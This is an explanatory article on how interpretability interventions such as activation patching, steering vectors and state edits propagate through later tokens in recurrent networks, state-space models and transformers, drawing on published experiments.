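# Interventions that run on through later tokens in recurrent and autoregressive models

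## What does it mean to intervene on a model that reads its own output?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. In much of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such models, researchers intervene by changing a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), its stored state or its tokens, then observe the effect. An intervention on a model that gives a single answer to a fixed input affects only that answer, but if the model goes on writing, a change at one step can alter the token chosen there and therefore the text it reads at every later step. The change can also reach later steps inside the model without changing the text.

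### Predicting a token and choosing one

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network first computes a score, called a logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

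A decoding method picks the next word from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, here "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about a third of the time. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, and lowering it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. The chosen word then joins the context, and the model computes a new distribution. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. Autoregressive generation repeats these steps for each new word.

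The decoding method affects how easily a researcher can isolate the effect of an intervention. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model with the same context always produces the same string. If a researcher changes an activation and the greedy text changes, the intervention caused the difference. Under sampling, two runs will usually differ even without an intervention, so the researcher has to separate its effect from random variation, for instance by using the same random (Gumbel) noise in the runs with and without the intervention. Greedy decoding is therefore better suited to experiments, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that practitioners rarely use it with large models because the text is generic and repetitive.

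### What the model carries from step to step

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give the update for the simplest version:

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $U$ and $W$ are weight matrices that stay the same at every step, and $g$ is a nonlinear function. The network computes its next-word probabilities from $h_t$, and everything it retains about earlier words has to fit into that one vector.

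Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, instead keep a record of every position. In each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how attention compares a token's query with the available keys, turns the match scores into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. In a model that writes from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the attention output at step $t$ therefore needs only the current query, but the keys and values of all tokens up to $t$. The program has already computed the earlier keys and values, so it stores and reuses them.

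That store is the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), it reduces the computation for attention at each step from quadratic to linear in the sequence length. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. It then processes one new token per step, adding that token's keys and values to the cache and attending to everything stored.

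Both kinds of model therefore carry something forward besides the text, but they do it differently. A recurrent network overwrites its state at each step, so a trace of step 1 reaches step 50 only if it survives forty-nine updates. A transformer at step 50 can attend directly to the keys and values it cached at step 1. In an ordinary run, the cache only saves computation, because the model could rebuild it from the text. But once a researcher has altered an activation and the change has reached the cached keys and values, the cache contains entries that the text alone would not reproduce. Rebuilding it from the text without the intervention would erase the change and leave only its effect on the text already generated.

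### Changing the inside of a model

The formal definition of an intervention comes from the theory of causal models. In the version given in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the researcher keeps the input fixed, sets the values of chosen variables, and lets the network compute everything else as usual. The paper's smallest example is a network with two hidden units that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. On the input (0, 1), the hidden units have values −0.34 and 0.94 and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. Setting the first unit to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

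Researchers usually take the values for an intervention on a large model from another run, because a made-up number might correspond to nothing the network ever computes. In this method, called activation patching or an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on one input, the source, records an activation at a chosen place, and puts it into a run on a different input, the base. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software library for interventions, uses "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source. The intervention leaves the base prompt unchanged but replaces part of an activation at the position of the country name with the corresponding part from the Italian run. If that part encodes the identity of the country, the prediction should move from "Madrid" towards "Rome". If the prediction doesn't change, the model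 may hold the information somewhere else, or hold a second copy of it.

In a variant of patching with two sources, Wu and colleagues took the activation at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the activation at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and patched both into the run on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" then appeared among the five highest-scoring next tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. This result on a single prompt demonstrates the tool and the kind of evidence it yields more than it establishes anything about GPT-2. The experiment also covers only one token, stopping at the point where a generating model would append its answer and read it.

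Steering adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to an activation to push the model's output in a chosen direction, whereas patching replaces the activation. Wu and colleagues demonstrate steering on TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, as it continues the prompt "Once upon a time there was a". At each step of generation, they take the embedding of "happy" or "sad" (the vector that represents the word at the model's input), multiply it by 0.3, and add it to the output of the feed-forward part of every layer.

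The term "intervention" covers both changing a model once, at one position in the prompt or one step of generation, and repeating the change at every step, as in the story example. If a researcher changes the model only once, any difference that remains twenty tokens later must have been carried forward by the model's state or by the text. If the researcher repeats the change, the difference at the twentieth token combines the effect of the change at that step with whatever remains from the previous nineteen. A story that stays sad for a whole page under constant steering is therefore not evidence that steering once would have kept it sad beyond the first sentence.

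### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

In free-running generation, each token the model produces becomes its next input. Under teacher forcing, the model instead reads a sequence supplied in advance, regardless of what it would have produced at each step. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) also calls free-running generation "closed loop" and teacher forcing "open loop".

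Teacher forcing began in the training of recurrent networks. Lamb and colleagues credit it to Williams and Zipser (1989), whose *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* derived a gradient-based method for training fully recurrent networks while they run. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, also credit a 1986 work by Jordan. The term is now used outside training too, and an objection to teacher forcing in one use does not necessarily apply to another.

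During training, the supplied sequence is the correct text. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the true history, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. The training procedure then discards the model's guess and continues with the true token. In a transformer, as Fahes and colleagues explain, the model receives the whole true sequence at once, and a mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so the model can train on all positions in parallel.

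The drawback of teacher forcing is exposure bias. *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a study of time-series forecasting, describes it as a weakness of models that have only seen perfect inputs, because small errors in their own predictions can throw them off once those predictions become the input. Lamb and colleagues compared hidden states from free running and teacher forcing in a recurrent network that generated vocal sounds. After 500 steps, the two sets of states occupied separate regions of a t-SNE plot, a flat picture of high-dimensional data. This evidence is only suggestive, since such plots distort distances and a recurrent network from 2016 is a poor guide to current language models. But it raises a real worry for interventions, because the states a researcher patches under teacher forcing may differ from those the same network passes through when it runs freely.

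**Scoring a model.** The probability a model gives a text is the probability of the first word multiplied by the probability of each later word given the words before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gives the continuation "all the" a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The model doesn't choose any words during this calculation. Exposure bias doesn't invalidate the result either, because the calculation concerns the given text, not what the model would have written.

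To analyse an intervention, a researcher runs the model twice over the same fixed text, once with the change and once without, and compares the predictions at each later position. In a recurrent example of this form, Wu and colleagues alter the state of a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, at one time step while it processes a ten-step base input fixed beforehand. Geiger and colleagues' definition leads naturally to the same design because inputs stay fixed under an intervention, and every later token is an input when a language model runs over a given text.

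Holding the later text fixed makes the two runs easy to compare, because both have the same word in the same place. But it can also replace the word the model would have written. Suppose the Italian patch succeeds and "Rome" becomes the most probable next word. If the fixed text has "Madrid" in that position, the model reads "Madrid" at the next step, and the effects of writing "Rome" never occur. The experiment therefore measures a controlled direct effect, the difference the patch makes with later tokens held fixed, and not the total effect, which includes the effects of any changes in those tokens.

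### Two routes from step 1 to step 3

Three steps are enough to show how a change at one step can affect later ones. Jurafsky and Martin draw a recurrent network "unrolled", with a separate copy for each time step, and generation can be drawn the same way. At step 1 the model reads the end of the prompt, computes a state $h_1$, and picks a token $y_1$ from it. At step 2 it combines $h_1$ with $y_1$ to get $h_2$, and picks $y_2$. At step 3 it combines $h_2$ with $y_2$ to get $h_3$, from which it predicts the next token. Now a researcher changes $h_1$ once and changes nothing else.

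Suppose first that the model picks the same $y_1$ as in the run without the intervention. At step 2 it reads the same word but starts from a different state, so $h_2$ differs. If $y_2$ is also the same, step 3 again receives the same word and a different state. The probabilities at step 3 therefore differ between the two runs even though the text so far is identical, because the change has been carried forward through the state alone.

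Suppose instead that the altered $h_1$ changes which token the model chooses at step 1. The model reads the new token at step 2 and continues a different text from then on. This is the token path. An intervention can keep affecting the output through this path even after its direct effect on the activations has faded, because a transformer that has written "Rome" keeps attending to that word.

Written out in full, a recurrent model offers four routes from $h_1$ to $h_3$:

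- $h_1 \to h_2 \to h_3$
- $h_1 \to y_1 \to h_2 \to h_3$
- $h_1 \to h_2 \to y_2 \to h_3$
- $h_1 \to y_1 \to h_2 \to y_2 \to h_3$

The state path is the only route that contains no $y$. Every other route passes through at least one generated token and so belongs to the token path, even if part of it runs through the state. In a transformer, the state path also includes a direct link from step 1 to step 3, because step 3 can attend to the keys and values stored at step 1.

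An intervention acts through the token path only if it changes the chosen token, which depends on how close the choice was. In the textbook example, "all" leads "the" by 0.3 in logits. Raising "the" by 0.2 leaves greedy decoding with "all", so the intervention has no effect through the token at that step. Raising it by 0.4 makes greedy decoding choose "the" instead. Sampling has no such threshold. The 0.2 increase raises the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.37, so it changes the sampled token in some runs but not in others.

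A researcher can also close either route on purpose. Teacher forcing closes the token path by fixing $y_1$ and $y_2$, so any difference at step 3 came through the state. To close the state path, the researcher can give the altered model's text to an unaltered copy, which computes its own state from those words. The two differences need not add up to the difference with both routes open, because the effect of a changed word can depend on the model's state when it reads that word.

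## How is one time step changed in a recurrent model, and how does the change travel?

Researchers usually intervene on a network with a hook, a small function attached to one part of the network that runs whenever that part produces an output and can overwrite the result. In a feed-forward network each part runs once per input, so one hook makes one change. But a recurrent network runs the same cell for every item in the sequence, so an ordinary hook on that cell changes every step, even when the researcher wants to change only one. If a researcher wants to set the state to zero at step 3 of a ten-step input, the hook will set it to zero at all ten steps, and the final state will hold no information about the inputs.

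pyvene, the intervention library from Wu and colleagues, solves this by keeping a state variable for each hook, so that the hook acts only at the chosen time step. Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, adds that the same notion of time helps with transformers when a researcher wants to follow an effect through generation. There too the program calls every layer again for each new token.

### One step of a GRU

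The library's example uses a GRU with a state of 32 numbers. Wu and colleagues generate two random sequences of ten input vectors, a base and a source, and pair step 6 of the source with step 3 of the base. In an interchange intervention with this pairing, the hook copies the state from step 6 of the source run into the base run at step 3, and the GRU then reads the remaining base inputs from step 4 onwards. (The printed code actually selects an intervention type that writes zeros, although it also supplies a source. Anyone who wants the copy should select the plain replacement type from the library's other patching examples.)

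When a researcher replaces the whole state of a one-layer GRU, the network behaves from step 4 on exactly as if it had read the source inputs up to step 6 and then the rest of the base. Running the network on that joined sequence, with no intervention, would give the same result. Full replacement is therefore a good check that the hook works, but learning what the parts of a state do requires replacing only some of it. The number of state vectors in the architecture also matters. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses GRUs rather than the older and more widely used LSTMs because a GRU carries only one state vector, while an LSTM carries two.

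The change at step 3 can reach the last step only through the recurrent state, because the base inputs are fixed and no generated tokens are fed back into the model.

Wu and colleagues also write that ordinary hooks fail on any recurrent or state-space model, which seems too broad. Mamba, a recurrent language model of the state-space family, can process every position of a given text in parallel, so a hook on a layer's output receives all positions at once and can alter just one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses such a hook on copies of Mamba-130M fine-tuned for two tasks, Parity (whether a count is odd or even) and Dyck-2 (matching two kinds of bracket). The procedure copies the output of layer 22 at one position from a run on a clean input into a run on a corrupted one, then measures how much of the lost logit for the correct label comes back:

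$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

The patch recovered 97.5% of the gap on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck-2. However, it was applied at the position where the model had to answer, with only one layer above it. The result therefore locates the information at layer 22 but does not show how a change would travel to later steps. Copying only part of a layer's activations has less effect. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), patching selected groups of dimensions in Mamba gave a sufficiency score of at most 0.58, which suggests that several groups produce the behaviour together.

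### How a small change is carried forward

Suppose a network updates its state by $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. A researcher runs it twice on the same inputs and, in one of the runs, adds a small change $\delta_k$ to the state at step $k$. At the next step the two states differ by approximately

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx J_{k+1}\,\delta_k, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial f(h_{s-1}, x_s)}{\partial h_{s-1}}$$

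The matrix $J_s$ is the Jacobian of the update. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the new state changes with one number in the old state. Applying the same approximation at every step up to $t$ gives a product:

$$\delta_t \approx J_t\,J_{t-1} \cdots J_{k+1}\,\delta_k$$

In the simplest recurrent network, with the update $h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$, each Jacobian is the matrix $U$ with its rows scaled by the slope of $g$ at that step. The inputs affect the product of the Jacobians only through those slopes, so the same change can fade on one text and last on another.

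A GRU gives the network more control over what lasts. Csordás and colleagues write its update as

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the proposed new content, $z_t$ is a set of gates between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Where a gate stands at 0.02, 98% of a change in that entry passes directly to the next step, and about 37% is left after 49 steps. Where the gate stands at 0.5, less than 1% is left after seven. This is only the direct part of the Jacobian, since the gates and the proposed content also depend on the previous state.

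Looking at one Jacobian at a time can give the wrong idea of how their product behaves. Suppose the state has two numbers. On odd steps, the network replaces the second number with twice the first and sets the first to zero. On even steps, it replaces the first number with twice the second and sets the second to zero. Applying either update twice in a row would set both numbers to zero, and both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, which normally indicates that changes die out. But when the updates alternate, a change in the first number becomes four times larger every two steps.

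This complication disappears when the state is a single number. Suppose the update is $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, and we add 1 to the state once in one of two otherwise identical runs. The inputs cancel when we subtract one run from the other, so the difference starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. After seven steps it is $0.9^7$, or about 0.478. Because the update is linear, this is exact for any inputs.

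If the network instead feeds 0.15 times its state back as its next input, so that $x_t = 0.15\,h_{t-1}$, each step multiplies the difference by 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05. The change grows to 1.41 after seven steps and 2.65 after twenty, compared with 0.12 after twenty steps when the inputs are fixed. The cell and the intervention are the same in both cases. A researcher who tested the change only on fixed inputs would wrongly conclude that it dies out in the running system.

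The same addition works for larger states as long as the feedback is smooth. If the next input is $x_t = \phi(h_{t-1})$, the matrix for each step becomes

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial h}$$

The first term is the state path and the second is the feedback. A language model's choice of word changes in discrete jumps, so the second term has no useful value for ordinary text.

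### Steering recurrent language models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether steering carries over from transformers to the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations at the answer letter over responses that displayed it and over responses that didn't, and used the difference as the steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. For several behaviours, steering had little or no effect in either model.

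Paulo and colleagues then computed the same kind of difference from the recurrent state and added it to the state, which they call state steering. This also changed the models' answers. Steering the activations and the state together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that steering the activations already changes the state, which fits the architecture, since each layer computes what it writes to its state from the activations it receives.

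The multiple-choice tests end at one answer letter, so they provide little evidence of how long an effect lasts. In a second demonstration, Paulo and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter RWKV for a story about dogs and added a vector to its state once, at the last token before the response. The vector was the state after "Use French" minus the state after "Write in English", added at half strength. The model wrote its story in French. One edit was enough in this example, but the French may have persisted because the model's own French tokens were fed back as input, not because the edit lasted in the state. The stories are also showcase examples, and the paper gives no success rate for them.

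### Editing a single write

More recent recurrent layers make it possible to follow an edit more exactly. Linear attention replaces the transformer's growing cache with a matrix of fixed size. For each token, the layer computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ and adds their outer product to the matrix, which is the table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. Later tokens read the matrix with a query and get back mostly those values whose keys match it. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the update for Gated DeltaNet, a layer of this kind in the Qwen3.5 language models:

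$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole state. The term in brackets removes part of what the state holds under the current key, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer erases and writes. State-space models follow the same general pattern of shrinking the old state and adding something for the new token. Young describes the addition in Mamba-2 as a diagonal update without the key-by-value form, while RWKV-7 combines two outer products.

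Suppose a researcher deletes or replaces the write of one token. As long as the later text stays the same, this layer makes the same later writes in both runs, so they cancel and leave

$$\delta S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,\delta S_{t-1}$$

This is the Jacobian product again, and it is exact for the state of this one layer. If the later keys don't overlap with the edit and every forget gate is 0.9, the edit shrinks as in the scalar example, to 0.478 after seven steps. But if a later token has the same unit-length key and writes at full strength, it erases the edit at once. A transformer's cached keys and values don't shrink or get erased in this way. If the edit changes a word the model generates, the later keys, values and gates change too, and the cancellation no longer holds.

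Young used this structure to test whether a learned component could replace one of the model's own writes. The component came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few entries from a dictionary. In WriteSAE, each entry, or atom, has the same outer-product form as a Gated DeltaNet write. Young trained it on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, as the model processed 5,000 passages of web text. At a position where an atom was active, Young replaced the model's write with the atom scaled by its activation and let the model continue through the text. Young then used KL divergence to measure how far the model's final predictions were from those of an unmodified run.

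The experiment compared inserting the learned atom with deleting the write and with inserting a random atom at the same coefficient. The learned atom gave predictions closer to those of the unmodified run than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, pooled over three layers.

| Layer | Learned atom (median KL) | Write deleted | Random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
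| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The ranking is consistent, but deletion is an easy baseline to beat. At layers 1 and 17, the learned atom removed less than a third of the divergence that deletion caused, so it fell well short of reproducing the original write. The absolute sizes are also hard to interpret. For one class of atoms, Young reports per-atom medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007, several hundred times smaller than the pooled value for layer 9.

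It isn't clear that the special shape of the atoms matters in Gated DeltaNet either. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, with each atom then reduced to a single outer product, did just as well at layer 9 (91.36% against 91.25%). The test carried over to Mamba-2, where atoms beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions and the matched shape did help. In a larger Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, the same method performed at chance, with atoms beating deletion at 48% of 600 positions. Young argues that the larger autoencoder learned to reconstruct the state accurately without learning the directions of individual writes.

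Young also derives a formula for what a small edit does to the logit of a word at a later step. If the edit consists of an addressing vector $w$ and a content vector $v$, then

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{word}} \approx G \cdot \langle w, q_t \rangle \cdot \langle v, W_U[\text{word}] \rangle$$

Here $G$ is the product of the forget gates between the edit and the later step, $q_t$ is the later query, and $W_U[\text{word}]$ is the word's output embedding, the vector the model uses to compute that word's logit. An edit can therefore remain in the state and still have no effect, either because no later query matches it or because its content doesn't favour any particular word.

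The formula fits the measured changes with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Young describes it in the main text as having no fitted parameters, but in the appendix fits $G$ by least squares for each combination of prompt, atom and word. The 0.98 is therefore better evidence that the response is linear than that the response can be calculated in advance. In a separate test of 2,000 edits at single positions, the formula predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between predicted and measured size was only 0.16.

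#### Letting the edited model write

All of these comparisons use existing text. Young also edited the state during generation, writing a direction chosen by the formula at three consecutive positions with three times the strength of the model's own write. For 300 target words that the unmodified model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared within the next 20 tokens under greedy decoding rose from 33.3% to 100%.

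Over all 1,200 trials, which included frequent, rare and semantically chosen targets, the success rate rose from 8.3% to 25%. A quarter of 1,200 is 300, so all the successes came from the middle-ranked group and none from the other 900 trials. Doubling the strength again lowered the overall rate to 16.7%. The edit gave no improvement in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2. Paulo and colleagues had already added vectors to the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024, though Young presents the result as the first steering at this level in a state-space or hybrid recurrent layer, as far as the author knows. Young's experiment seems to be new in editing the state in the form of the layer's own writes.

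In another experiment, Young amplified atoms associated with sentence boundaries throughout generation in the 4-billion-parameter model, and the average number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2 over 40 prompts. Amplifying random atoms raised the average to 19.0, although Young ran that control only at a higher dose. Because the amplification continued throughout generation, as in the constantly steered stories, the result isn't evidence that a single edit would last.

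### When a linear edit fails

State steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the state, so that adding the right vector changes the concept. Csordás and colleagues searched for such directions in some small GRUs and did not find them. They trained the networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in free-running generation. They intervened on the state at the end of the reading phase, which has to contain the entire sequence.

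For their first intervention, they assumed that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions in the state. They trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions, replaced the dimensions for chosen positions with those from a source run, and let the unmodified GRU generate the output. They counted the edit as a success if the output was the base sequence with exactly the chosen symbols replaced. It succeeded every time with 1,024 hidden units and 91% of the time with 512. With 48 or 64 units it never succeeded, even though those networks repeated unedited sequences with 95% and 97% accuracy. In a second version, they looked for directions that encode pairs of neighbouring symbols and changed one symbol at a time. This succeeded only 1% of the time at the two smallest sizes.

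This is because of how the gates close. In the larger networks, different gates close sharply at different times, and each freezes the part of the state that holds one symbol. In the smallest networks, all the gates close gradually and together, so the network writes each later symbol into the same dimensions at a smaller scale. The number 0.372 is a rough analogy. It holds a 3, a 7 and a 2 at different scales, and changing the 7 to a 5 means subtracting 0.02. Similarly, no dimension in the smallest networks holds one symbol alone, so a symbol can't be changed by swapping out its own part of the state.

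Csordás and colleagues therefore learned an edit that adds the difference between the vectors for the new and old symbols, scaled according to position. Its accuracy was 83% with 48 units and 87% with 64. These edits also had to keep working when the model generated from its own outputs.

The same search for directions succeeded on small networks that did not read back their own outputs, which makes it less likely that the search fails because the networks are small. These are tiny models on an artificial task, and the larger ones did store symbols in separate directions. Even so, when a steering vector or a patched subspace has no effect, the researcher can't conclude that the state lacks the information.

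### Injecting a state into an agent

Recurrent networks can also serve as policies, which choose an agent's actions from its observations. As in language modelling, an output affects the next input. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained GRU policies to navigate small mazes in which the agent saw only the nine squares around it. After each success the agent returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had found on earlier attempts. Over repeated attempts, the agent settled into an efficient route and its hidden state settled into a repeating cycle.

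Li and colleagues replaced an agent's blank memory at the start of an episode with a state taken from such a cycle. The time agents needed to settle on the best path peaked at about 250 steps with a blank memory and about 50 with the injected state, which let them skip most of the exploration.

Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to find which part of the state was responsible. The method finds the directions in the hidden state that correlate most strongly with the shape of the agent's path. When they kept only the top directions and replaced the rest with random noise, the histogram peak stayed at about 50 steps. Randomising only the top directions moved the peak back to about 250 steps but not far beyond, so the noise seems to have erased the stored route without otherwise damaging the agent. They conclude that these directions are necessary and sufficient for the faster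 navigation. The evidence comes from one type of policy in one kind of maze, and they report it as histogram peaks.

The state is injected only once but has a long effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the routes by which that effect travels. The injected state influences the first action, which moves the agent, so it then sees different squares. This matches the token path in a language model, except that the agent's output affects its next input through the maze.

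They also compared paired runs, with a tiny disturbance to one of them. The gap between the runs shrank on average over 1,000 steps in trained policies and grew in untrained ones. The measure is the average logarithm of the factor by which the gap changes at each step, which in the scalar example would be −0.105 with fixed inputs and +0.049 with feedback. This finding is compatible with the injection's long effect because the tiny disturbances hit agents that had already settled into a cycle, and the dynamics pulled them back to it. The injection takes an agent that hasn't yet explored and moves it straight into the cycle, a change far too large for the Jacobian approximation to describe.

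Li and colleagues also calculated eigenvalues at 50 points along one cycle and found no sign of growth at any of them. This is weaker evidence, because the calculation leaves out the inputs, and because the product of several updates can produce growth even when the eigenvalues of each update show none, as in the example of the two alternating updates.

Li and colleagues also replayed a recorded sequence of observations to 100,000 random starting states, regardless of what the policy did. Many of the states settled into stable cycles, but in most of those cycles the policy chose actions that would not have produced the recorded observations. They call these mismatched cycles ghost orbits. Ghost orbits persist only while the researcher supplies the inputs, because an agent acting for itself would soon see something different and leave the cycle.

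## How does a change travel in a transformer while it generates?

A change that enters a transformer's KV cache stays there at full size, unlike a change in a recurrent state. Its effect at a later step depends on how strongly the model attends to it at that step.

### One patched position

Suppose a researcher replaces the hidden state at position 5 of a prompt, the vector that layer 10 of a 28-layer model passes to layer 11. Each layer multiplies the states it receives by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values, as *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) explains. Layers 11 to 28 therefore compute different keys and values for position 5. The keys and values of layers 1 to 10 don't change, because the model computed them before the replacement.

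At position 6, nothing differs until layer 11. There the model compares the query of position 6 with the altered key of position 5. In general, the output of one attention head at position $j$ is

$$o_j = \sum_{i \le j} a_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Suppose position 5 has an attention weight of 0.2. If the patch changes only its value, by $\delta$, the head's output changes by $0.2\,\delta$. If the patch also changes the key so that the match score rises by 1, the weight of position 5 goes up to about 0.40, and all other positions together drop from 0.8 to 0.60. A changed key can therefore alter what the model takes from words that nobody touched.

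The head's output goes into the hidden state of position 6, which changes that position's keys and values from layer 12 upwards. Position 7 can receive the change from position 5 or position 6. Each time the change moves to a later position, it also moves up at least one layer. A single move can cover any distance, but the number of layers limits the change to at most 18 moves.

The change also doesn't pass directly to lower layers. As long as the text stays the same, layers 1 to 10 at every later position compute exactly what they would have without the patch. The patch can affect these layers only by changing a generated token, which enters at the bottom of the network and so affects every layer at its position.

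If the researcher patches the state after layer 28 instead, no layer remains to turn it into keys and values, so the patch does not change the cache. It changes only the logits at that position. At the end of the prompt, those logits determine the next token, so the patch can affect later steps through the choice of token. At earlier prompt positions, the generation program ignores the logits, so the patch has no effect. When the later text is fixed, the architecture therefore prevents a last-layer patch from affecting later steps, and the lack of an effect is not evidence about what the state means.

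Patching at a lower layer doesn't guarantee a larger effect, because higher layers may overwrite the change. Even a patch well before the last layer can come too late if later positions have already copied the relevant information in the layers below it.

### What one state holds about later words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how far ahead they could predict the output of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model, from a single hidden state. In their example, the model completes "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the state at "in" to the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then predicts "New" and then "York", the copied state held information about more than the next word.

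The method worked best when ten vectors trained to bring out the information replaced the unrelated prompt. At the best layers, it then predicted the model's later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which guesses each token from the one before it. Accuracy peaked in the middle of the network, around layer 14, and rose with the model's confidence. For the token after next, accuracy was 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%.

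The bigram baseline matters because Pal and colleagues used teacher forcing. When they tested for "York", they had already supplied "New", whatever the altered run had predicted. They also tested only where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text. The experiment shows what a trained prompt can extract from a state, which may be more than the model uses when it writes.

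### Redirecting a rhyme several words ahead

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests use directly, on rhyming couplets. After the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the model has to end the next line on a rhyme such as "night", which comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. Ma and Rui replaced a hidden state with the one from a run in which the first line ended in "fear", let the model write, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear" instead. They patched either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, one layer at a time. For each layer, they drew 20 samples from each of five pairs of prompts.

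One of their prompts had a first line ending in "silent doom", followed by the first three words of the next line, "when suddenly they". When the state at "doom" was replaced with the state at "dread" from a line ending in "silent dread", the model finished with "heard a creaking bed". The three supplied words were the same with and without the replacement, so the words themselves can't have carried the change.

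In most models, only the last word mattered. Gemma-3-27B was the exception. Patching its last word worked in the early layers and stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. At layer 33, a newline patch redirected 63% of the rhymes, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. When Ma and Rui patched all layers of one position together, they got these rates for the largest model in each family and the next Gemma down:

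| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the positions after the newline never redirected the rhyme in any model.

In the larger models of all three families, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) could still predict the coming rhyme from the state at the newline. In Qwen and Llama, though, this information evidently has little or no effect on what they write. This is a good reason not to treat a successful probe or Future Lens prediction as evidence of a plan.

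Ma and Rui traced the change in Gemma to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, the three strongest attend almost entirely to the last word. To isolate this route, they first ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then put those outputs into a second run that was otherwise unmodified. This redirected 57% of the rhymes, about nine-tenths as many as replacing the newline's whole state did. Doing the same with random sets of heads redirected none.

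The heads also explain the timing. A patch to the last word after layer 30 does not change the keys and values that these heads use, so the newline still receives the original rhyme. Ma and Rui describe the last-word effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B as uniformly high across layers. But the effect must vanish at the final layer, because no later position can attend to a state altered there.

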